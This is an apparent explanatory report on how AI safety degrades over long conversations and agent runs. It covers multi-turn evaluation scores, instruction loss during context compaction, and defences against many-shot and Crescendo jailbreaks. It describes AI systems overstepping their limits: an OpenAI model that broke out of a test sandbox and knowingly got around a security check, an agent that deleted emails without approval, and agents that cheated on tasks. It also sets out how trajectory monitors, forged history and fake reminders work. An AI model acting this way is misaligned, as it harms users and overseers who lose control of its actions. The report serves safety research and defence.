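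These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Conversation length may not explain the drop from 99% to 60%, although the drop resembles the failure that OpenAI described in August 2025. Anthropic does not report how long the conversations were, and the two tests differ in several other ways that could explain the drop. The scores also may not hold for Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

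### How Anthropic grades a conversation

Each test starts with a specification in which Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the person's character, aims and tactics. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the user's messages, and the model under test answers them. Anthropic grades the finished conversation against a rubric specific to that type of risk. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved properly throughout.

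Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores between subjects, because each subject has its own rubric. Fable 5.1 scored 84% on child safety and 60% on suicide and self-harm, but the second score may be lower only because its rubric is stricter.

The card gives the most detail about a new set of tests on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The tests consist of 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. The simulated users reveal their deceptive aims gradually, which makes the tests much closer to Crescendo than to many-shot jailbreaking. Some of their requests look like ordinary work, such as editing text or sorting posts. A conversation counts as a failure if the model gives partial help towards a harmful result, even if it never completes the request.

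A simulated user played by an AI can respond to what the model writes, unlike a fixed list of messages, but this means no two models have quite the same conversation. If a model refuses early, the simulated user may make several more attempts to persuade it, while a model that half agrees may get an easier follow-up question. Differences between two models' scores therefore partly reflect differences in what the simulated user asked.

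Anthropic runs the tests both on the model alone, through the API, and with a nearly final version of the claude.ai system prompt. In an earlier post on users' well-being, Anthropic explained that it leaves the prompt out to get "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies". Neither setup includes the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in those safeguards, so they are the same model for these tests.

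### The scores

The table gives the September card's appropriate response rates for recent Claude models. In each cell, the first figure is for the model without a system prompt and the second is for the model on claude.ai. Mythos 5 is not available on claude.ai.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Child safety | Election integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) / 94% (±7) | 84% (±6) / 100% | 90% (±5) / 88% (±6) |
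| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) / 90% (±9) | 86% (±4) / 99% (±2) | 91% (±4) / 91% (±5) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) / 90% (±6) | 88% (±3) / 96% (±2) | 91% (±4) / 87% (±4) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) / 100% | 88% (±5) / 98% (±2) | 88% (±6) / 93% (±5) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | 89% (±5) | 93% (±5) |

Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to at least 99% of single messages in all three subjects, with or without the system prompt. On child safety, the rate was 99.90% for single messages without the prompt, compared with 84% for conversations.

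Anthropic does not state how many conversations about suicide and self-harm it ran, but the margins of error give a rough idea. If they are 95% intervals, 60% ±14 corresponds to about 50 conversations, and the model failed in about 20 of them. The same calculation gives more than 2,000 single messages. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have narrower margins than Fable 5.1, which always reasons before it answers. This is probably because Anthropic pools the results with step-by-step reasoning on and off for models that offer both.

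The differences between models in the first column mean little because there were so few conversations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how large the random variation can be. They differ only in their outer safeguards, yet without a system prompt Fable 5 scored 58% and Mythos 5 54%, a gap of about two conversations.

Fable 5's score of 100% may also overstate its reliability. If it made no mistakes in 50 conversations on claude.ai, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 had put Fable 5 at 96% on the same test. Anthropic attributes such changes between cards to routine updates of its evaluations.

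### Why the gap does not isolate length

The most basic difference between the two scores is that a single-message test counts one answer, while a conversation has several and fails if any of them is bad. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being bad, 40% of ten-answer conversations would fail, the rate Anthropic found for Fable 5.1, even if the model got no worse as the conversation went on.

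Repetition probably doesn't explain all of this, however. The model failed on only 0.7% of single messages. At that rate, a conversation would need about 73 answers to reach a 40% chance of failure, and the simulated conversations were probably shorter. So the model probably gave worse individual answers in conversations, or Anthropic judged them more strictly.

Conversations are quite possibly graded more strictly than single messages, because the two tests use different standards. An answer to a single message passes if it does not assist the harm, while in a conversation the model has to behave "appropriately" under the rubric, which could cover much more. For example, Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, or agreed with a user's fears about asking for help, though always in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed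 the person to human support. Such an answer might pass if graded only on whether it assisted the harm, but fail if graded on how well it responded to someone in distress.

The two tests also use different messages. The single messages cover seven languages and include many plain requests. The simulated users have a character and a plan, and may pressure the model in ways that none of the single messages do. Replaying the end of a failed conversation without its beginning, as Wei and colleagues did with jailbreaks, would help separate the effect of these differences from the effect of length.

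Anthropic's results for these tests do not include the turn at which each conversation went wrong, so even a fair comparison between single messages and conversations wouldn't show when the failures happen. Two models could both score 60% if one gave its bad answers at the very start and the other behaved well for 15 messages before failing, even though only the second has a problem with long conversations.

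Changes from one model to the next also suggest that the subject matters more than any general weakness in conversation. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, although the two were comparable overall. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. If a new model were generally better or worse at keeping its safeguards through a conversation, its scores should move in the same direction in most subjects. This evidence is only indirect, since a change in how a model handles one subject could hide a general effect.

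### What reviewers saw in the transcripts

The best evidence of drift in the September card comes from people reading the transcripts rather than from the scores. Anthropic's policy experts found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" earlier in the same conversation. A model that was too permissive from the start would not show this change.

The reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. This problem is different because it can occur in the first answer, and a longer conversation might correct it. Both failures lower the appropriate response rate, and Anthropic does not report how often each occurred. It writes that the patterns were "not pervasive" and that the claude.ai system prompt partly mitigates them.

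Anthropic concludes that the model's ability to sustain its judgements over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement". This is Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's statement about long interactions, but it is a narrower admission. It is based on simulated conversations of unstated length, and Anthropic does not suggest that the model's safety training degrades.

In some transcripts, the model became more cautious as the conversation went on instead of drifting toward compliance. When a simulated user asked Opus 5 about the tactics of people who abuse children, the model accepted that the question was about prevention and gave more detail than Anthropic thought wise. It refused as later messages made the bad intent clearer. In the election tests, Fable 5.1 generally kept refusing when a user presented the same harmful request in new ways, but in one case it refused to produce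 a list of fake supporters while describing how to make one.

That last failure would be easy to miss in a count of refusals, because the model never stopped refusing. The same problem can occur with single messages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate across all subjects was 94.67%, almost two points below Opus 5's, and most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic says it grades this test conservatively and that many of the answers it marked down actively discouraged drug use.

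Longer answers may add to the problem. Opus 5 tended to write longer answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that this sometimes led it to reveal more operational detail while explaining a refusal. In conversations about self-harm, its answers were often long and roundabout, which could overwhelm someone in distress. Writing more also gives a model more chances to fail the rubric, so an analysis by conversation length would have to separate the number of turns from the number of words the model writes in each.

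Anthropic does not score conversations about disordered eating and tests them only by having experts read the transcripts. The experts found that Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates for users who described restricting their food, mostly to persuade them to eat more.

### How much the system prompt helps

The system prompt makes the largest difference in the table. For suicide and self-harm, it raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 percentage points, cutting the share of failed conversations from 40% to 6%. It raised the scores of the other three models available on claude.ai by 21 to 42 points. Small samples can't explain an effect of this size.

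The prompt also cut the share of harmful single messages that Fable 5.1 answered badly, across all subjects, from 5.33% to 0.47%. This 91% reduction is similar to the 85% reduction for the conversations about suicide and self-harm, so the prompt appears to give the model better guidance in conversations of any length. There is no sign that it works by counteracting the effects of a long conversation.

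Much of the benefit probably comes from specific instructions. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic added language that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even if the user insists that it is. Existing instructions dealt with other weaknesses its experts had found. On election integrity, by contrast, Fable 5.1 scored 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, and the other models showed no consistent gain either.

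The 94% figure is somewhat optimistic because Anthropic changed the prompt to address failures it found in its tests, then tested the model with a nearly final version of that prompt. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but real users will raise problems that Anthropic's experts did not anticipate. Anthropic says the new language only partly mitigated the weaknesses.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless single messages without the prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai, so the increase in unnecessary refusals is small. Anthropic reports this measure only for single messages, so the published rates would not show whether a model becomes too suspicious later in a conversation. For example, it might treat an ordinary question as a warning sign because the user mentioned feeling low an hour earlier.

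Context saturation may weaken a system prompt's effect as more text follows it, as happened to the safety instruction in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment with a small open model. If something similar happened on claude.ai, Fable 5.1's score in very long conversations could fall from 94% towards the 60% it gets without the prompt. But Fable 5.1 is a far more capable model, so its score might also stay at 94%. The published results don't include conversation lengths, so they can't settle this.

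Companies that build products on the API don't get the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress or minors may be present. Without these safeguards, a company's product is closer to the 60% model, although Anthropic's production classifiers may catch some of the failures.

### Comparing cards over time

Anthropic has published conversation scores with several models, but they may not form a reliable trend. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that card's appendix, reports that the model scored 94% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. By July, the score had fallen to 54% with Mythos 5.

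Part of that fall may be real. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and wrote that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with them. But the tests also changed, and *Section 8* links Mythos Preview's high score to updated graders that checked, among other things, whether the model referred people to crisis services. Anthropic has since noted repeatedly that updating its evaluations changes older models' scores.

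Comparisons within one card are more reliable, because Anthropic reruns or updates the older models' results. In the July card, Opus 4.8 scored 61% without a system prompt and 85% on claude.ai, while Opus 5 scored 69% and 90%. Both differences favour the newer model but are within the margins of error. The card for Opus 5.5 describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. These releases therefore provide no clear evidence that conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt have become either safer or more dangerous.

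Independent checks are also limited. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does not test the models. An outside group would need Anthropic's specifications and rubrics to repeat the conversation tests.

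### Testing the finished product

The scores so far describe the model without its outer safeguards. For computer security, Anthropic also tests Fable 5.1 with those safeguards in place, using an automated attacker that can query the model up to 400 times in pursuit of a concrete goal. Software checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

A test with four hundred queries measures how well a model resists repeated attempts, but not necessarily how it behaves in long conversations. When the safeguards block a request, the attacker can go back to an earlier point and try something else, which removes the failed attempt from the conversation. The model might therefore face hundreds of attempts without ever having a very long context. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated attempts account for much of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks.

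Outside testers also had little success. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 queries about computer security, half clearly harmful and half with both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker obtained useful information for two queries, both from the second group. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

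Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged that in ten, the testers had made requests that its policy allows individually and had never shown the model their overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. These ten cases are almost the reverse of context saturation, because the model had too little context to recognise the harm. They are also a reason not to treat short contexts as a complete defence.

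These computer-security results cannot be compared with the 60% score for suicide and self-harm. The security tests cover a different subject, include classifiers and look for concrete harmful results, whereas the conversation tests judge the quality of the model's behaviour. A classifier that detects attack code would not stop a badly worded reply to someone in distress.

### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the safety scores of the 3 October version with those of the 15 August version, which was in use when the company made its statement about long conversations.

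The main measure, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of outputs that another language model judges not to break the relevant policy. For messages that express an intention to self-harm, the score rose from 87.4% in August to 93.3% in October. Scores rose in most other subjects, but the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI also added tests for mental health, on which the October version scored 92.6%, and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, on which it scored 97.6%.

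OpenAI's 93.3% and Anthropic's 60% measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT is safer. OpenAI checks whether the output contains something that policy forbids, while Anthropic checks whether the model behaved properly throughout a conversation with a simulated user. A curt answer that offered no support might pass OpenAI's test and fail Anthropic's. Both companies also chose difficult cases, so neither figure shows how often real conversations go wrong.

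OpenAI breaks these scores down by subject but not by conversation length. A breakdown by length would be most interesting for emotional reliance, since people don't usually become dependent on a chatbot in one exchange. A high score shows that the model rarely produced forbidden content in the test, but not whether its answers changed between a user's first and tenth weeks.

OpenAI's card for its newer voice models follows the same approach. On adversarial prompts written for the test, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 98% for self-harm and 84% for mental health, compared with 72% and 57% for AVM, the earlier voice system. Both gains are large, though mental health remains the lowest-scoring subject. The scores don't show whether the gains last through an hour of talking.

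OpenAI's evidence on conversation length comes instead from its blog posts of October 2025, which accompanied the GPT-5 addendum, and May 2026. So OpenAI has claimed more than Anthropic about long conversations in particular, but has explained less clearly how it builds and grades its conversation tests.

Developers have started to extend some of their tests. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment testing now covers longer tasks. This testing looks for harmful behaviour that the model initiates as well as cooperation with misuse. The September card for Fable 5.1 also has a section on long context, but it is in the capabilities chapter. A model can use a long context without keeping its safeguards there, as Fu and colleagues showed with models that understood a scattered request but failed to refuse it.

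The table compares the main documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's 2024 study, which did vary prompt length. "Not reported" means that a developer gives results for conversations but doesn't break them down by length. The table leaves out the two companies' joint evaluation of August 2025 and doesn't cover what Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers test.

| Developer | Document | Date | What it tested | Results by length |
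|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many-shot jailbreaking study | April 2024 | Invented examples in a single prompt | Yes, up to nearly 70,000 tokens |
| OpenAI | Addendum to the GPT-5 card | October 2025 | Forbidden content in two versions of ChatGPT's default model | No, scores are by subject |
| OpenAI | Post on sensitive conversations | October 2025 | Difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide | In a chart; the text gives one overall figure |
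| OpenAI | Post on context and safety summaries | May 2026 | Risks that emerge within or across conversations | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 card | July 2026 | Whole conversations with simulated users | Not reported |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | September 2026 | Whole conversations with simulated users, with and without the claude.ai prompt | Not reported |

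## What happens to an AI agent's instructions when its context fills up?

The conversations in those tests involve a real or simulated person, but an AI agent can fill its context window with little human input. An agent's input grows with each message, as in a chat, and also with each tool call, such as a file search. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Earendil's guide to the coding agent Pi, explains that the agent program adds each tool's result to the history and sends everything to the model again. A ten-word restriction from the user may soon be followed by several hundred thousand tokens of search results, error logs and the agent's own notes.

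Much of the text that fills an agent's context is no longer useful. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, Franke (2026) gave an agent a debugging job followed by an unrelated programming task. When the agent kept its full history, it ended with 912,492 tokens in its context. When it could replace old tool results with short notes, it ended with 231,951, about a quarter as many. This was one exploratory case, and another pair of runs showed no reduction.

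### Restrictions the agent can still see

A model can stop following a restriction that is still in its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models as they debugged a simulated web application. Early on, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and software checked which rules the report followed.

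With 20 extra tool descriptions in its context, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Of the three other models for which Gamage had rule-by-rule results, two showed the same pattern, and Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any point. The longest contexts were only about 35,000 tokens.

Gamage attributes the effect to attention dilution but did not measure attention. In a control test on two other models, neutral tool descriptions of similar length accounted for at most 38% of the effect, so length can't be the whole cause. The requirements may also reinforce themselves, because every reply with an incident number gives the model another example to continue, while a ban leaves nothing to copy. The result may not apply to rules with real stakes, since a model may follow a ban on bullet points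 less strictly than a ban on deleting files.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 agent runs and found that a growing context worsened failures to remember constraints. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models had more trouble extracting facts from dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same. Newer instructions can also displace older ones. OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's mid-task message for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints.

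### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described its internal use of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It also took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to it. In one case, the model broke out of a restricted test environment to publish results that it had instructions to post only to Slack. In another, it got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

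When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting caused some of the failures. OpenAI did not publish the length of the runs or the size of the improvement, so it is impossible to tell how many failures forgetting caused.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for the two incidents. In the first, the model had conflicting instructions because the benchmark asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It may have forgotten the user's instruction by then, but it also spent an hour trying to get out of the test environment, whereas earlier models had given up. In the second incident, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the check, so it knew the check was there.

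The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, reaches a similar conclusion: "Goals are trumping instructions." He accepts that better memory probably helped somewhat but argues that it does not solve the central problem. This kind of persistence is a different failure from context saturation. A long run gives the model more attempts, but the model could make the same choice with a nearly empty context window.

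### Watching the whole trajectory

Many safety controls check one action at a time. Suppose a company forbids an agent from sending customer data to outsiders. The agent copies a customer list into a working folder, later adds the folder to a backup list, and then runs the backup to an outside service. Each step looks routine, but together they break the rule. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of steps, called its trajectory, for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

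To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the share of actions caught before and after, or the false alarm rate. The model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every replay. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

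The "low severity" category also included at least one near miss. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It has since introduced similar monitoring for customers who use GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, the monitor doesn't hold each action for approval, so an agent may have finished an action before the monitor stops it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. A monitor of whole trajectories also has to handle long inputs, and the classifiers in *LongGuard* did badly on those.

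### What a summary can leave out

When an agent on a long task runs out of room, most agent programs use compaction, and the model usually writes the summary itself.

Suppose a user writes, "Free up space on the shared drive, and ask me before deleting anything." The agent spends an hour listing folders and comparing files. When its context window is nearly full, it writes a summary that lists the goal of freeing up space, the 412 duplicate files it found, and the next step of removing them. The summary is accurate but omits the request to ask first, so an agent working from it will probably delete the files without asking.

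Something like this apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

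It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted Yue's entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions hundreds of emails. Yue's screenshot shows the agent planning to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list", which fits The Daily Star's account better. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails.

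Yue herself blamed compaction, but she had some doubts. When another user suggested that instructions to "be proactive" might have been responsible, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. She sent those messages within about three minutes, and the program may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have ignored them.

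### Testing the explanation

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent running on GPT-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval before deleting any. The program compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it did so afterwards without approval.

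The summary omitted the restriction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the restriction. Losing the instruction therefore seems to be the main cause of the deletions, but not the only one. When the user repeated the restriction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because the summary had already presented deletion as the task.

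In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) got similar results from seven models on nine simulated office tasks. Each task had a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule was still in the summary in 81 of the compacted runs. The agents broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the runs where it remained.

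Chen also tried to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out, and never once the rule was put back. This is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations. But 5,900 tokens is very short for an agent, so the test can't rule out that length also has an effect in a context a hundred times as long.

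The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. On the five tasks with rules specific to an organisation, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's, so a model may look reliable because it writes better summaries.

### How often restrictions survive

Estimates of how many restrictions survive compaction vary widely. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, an average of 17% survived. They mostly used small open models to write the summaries, and two of their three sets of test contexts joined separate conversations, which may have made a single early instruction look irrelevant. Restrictions survived more often when the context was shorter, when they appeared near its end, and when the user had marked them as important.

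Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much higher rate in real use. They examined 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and 81% of the users' instructions survived the next compaction. The losses were very uneven, however:

| Type of instruction | Share lost in compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
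| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Instructions like "Ask me before deleting anything" are among the types that disappear most often. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a restriction. An agent can also work out what it was building from its files, but a user's restriction may not be written down anywhere else.

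Losses also build up over a long task because each new summary draws on the last. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the program running the agents explicitly asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

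Compaction did not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could instead lead agents to leave the rule out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it.

Whether a restriction is lost depends on whether it is in the text that the program removes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that constraints are lost when a context is rewritten, not when it is shortened. It cites a method that replaces old tool results with placeholders and solves as many programming tasks as summarisation does. But that method left the original request in place, along with any restrictions in it. When Chen dropped the oldest text without rewriting anything, agents broke the rules 38% of the time, more often than with summaries.

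### A full window, then an empty one

Compaction fits the broad definition of context saturation because it happens when the window fills up and can stop a user's restriction from working. But right after compaction the window is mostly empty again, so the model is not overloaded with text. It is also not disobeying any instruction it can still read, and nobody has attempted a jailbreak.

Compaction also doesn't change a model's safety training. In Chen's tests, it raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Rules in the system prompt were also preserved, because the program didn't summarise that text. OpenAI's 2025 statement that safety training may degrade in long conversations concerns a different failure,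 so these results don't support it.

An agent can lose more than a restriction if the program resets its context. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI incident report from October 2026 about an agent that took up an unrelated, malicious email task after a reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an email but never ran them. Losing a restriction can't explain where the new task came from.

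With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative to repeated summaries in Codex, its coding agent. The agent can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The user's original restriction remains available, but the agent has to search for it. If its notes include only the next step, removing 412 duplicates, the agent may have no reason to search.

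## Which defences hold as the context grows?

The forms of context saturation have different causes, so a defence that works against one can be useless against another. Searchable notes, for example, may help an agent recover a lost instruction, but they would not stop a many-shot jailbreak, which works through text the model can still see. Keeping the context short comes closest to defending against every form.

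### Limits on length

Anthropic wrote in its 2024 post that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. A 4,000-token window would hold only about 15 examples as long as those in its study, but it couldn't hold a long contract. A small window would also make another form of context saturation worse, because it fills up sooner and the application has to cut or summarise the user's instructions earlier.

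Microsoft limited the number of turns instead. In February 2023, it had spent a week testing its Bing chatbot with a limited group of users. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about that week, gave two likely causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The second cause depends on what the user writes, so it could affect short chats too.

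A follow-up *The new Bing & Edge* post announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. After five turns, users had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft expected this to affect few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But users asked for longer chats, and five days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the change, said that only "a handful of cases" had prompted the cap, and that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions. By the end of March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

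The posts give no rate of bad answers before or after the cap, so its effect is unknown. A turn limit does not stop a many-shot prompt, which needs only one turn, and Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons in no more than five turns. A limit would probably have helped more in a case like Allan Brooks's, because he would have had to keep starting new conversations without the earlier flattery in the context.

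Current chat applications tend to manage length in other ways. Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages* explains that a message too long for a chat produces an error message with advice to use smaller attachments or start a new conversation. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude automatically summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so users can continue, but the summary may leave out something they asked for.

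### Changing or screening the prompt

Anthropic's best result against many-shot jailbreaking came from adding text before and after the prompt warning the model against being jailbroken. On deception requests with 205 harmful examples, this reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%. Results for shorter prompts followed a similar trend.

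The position of the added text may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues tested a single refusal example, which worked far better after the user's request than at the start of the prompt. Anthropic put its refusal examples at the start, but put half of its warning at the end. Anthropic did not test the two halves of the warning separately, so the wording could also have mattered.

Anthropic did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use. If a company gave a model 200 correctly sorted complaints as examples, some of them abusive, a warning about jailbreaks could make the model refuse to sort the next one. Anthropic called for tests of this trade-off. It also wrote that it was "remaining vigilant about variations of the attack that might evade detection", since some of its methods depended on recognising an attack before changing the prompt.

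*Rapid Response* (2024) shows why that concern was reasonable. Meta's Llama Guard 2, an input classifier, stopped every plain many-shot prompt. The researchers then altered the prompts to influence the classifier, which is itself a language model, and the attack got past it. They made this small change so they could use the attack in a study of something else, so a determined attacker would probably have found it too.

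### Keeping the history on the server

In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* warned that most providers rely on the user's software to send the conversation history with each request, and that many systems accept it with little checking. Someone using the API can add fabricated answers to that history, and the model can't distinguish them from its own.

A provider can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the conversation. If the recipe assistant's server stores the first five exchanges, the user's software sends only the new question about dessert. The server adds that question to the stored text, so the user cannot insert an invented answer. According to Microsoft, ChatGPT and its own Copilot keep the history this way and are not vulnerable to invented earlier turns.

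The provider can also sign the conversation history and leave it with the user. Its server uses a secret key to calculate a code from the conversation, then checks the code when the user sends the conversation back. Changing one word of an earlier answer would make the check fail. The check would also fail if an application summarised its own history, so the provider would have to write the summaries itself or sign them separately.

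Both methods have drawbacks. Microsoft explains that providers chose not to store conversations because that design is easier to scale. Developers could also no longer use invented turns for the legitimate purpose of showing a model how to answer. Neither method protects an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, where the user controls the entire input.

Keeping the conversation history on the server prevents users from forging earlier turns, but those turns can still be harmful. This defence therefore doesn't stop Crescendo, in which the model itself wrote all the answers. A user can also paste an invented transcript into a single message, so a many-shot prompt can still reach the model. Ackerman and Panickssery addressed that problem by removing the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant, which they thought made the harmful pattern more noticeable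 to the model. They combined this with the training that flattened the many-shot curve in their small Llama model.

### Reminders

If instructions lose influence as more text follows them, repeating them near the end should help. Anthropic does this in its Claude apps by attaching a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of a user's message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) says the reminder is there to "help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". It was still in use in November, when Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed it among six kinds of reminder and warning. Neither description states how long a conversation must be before the reminder appears or how much it improves Claude's answers.

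The reminder arrives inside the user's message, so a user could write a fake one. Anthropic's prompt therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions. A reminder that claims to lift a restriction should then look suspicious, provided the model still follows the system prompt at that point in the conversation.

The reminders have annoyed some users. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that they turn Claude "from collaborator to critic" in front of the user, and argues that safety mechanisms should stay out of sight. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a site for people with AI companions, describes a new wave of complaints in 2026. These accounts show that a change of tone can upset people who have talked to Claude for a long time, but not how often the reminder appears when nothing is wrong or how often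 it prevents harm.

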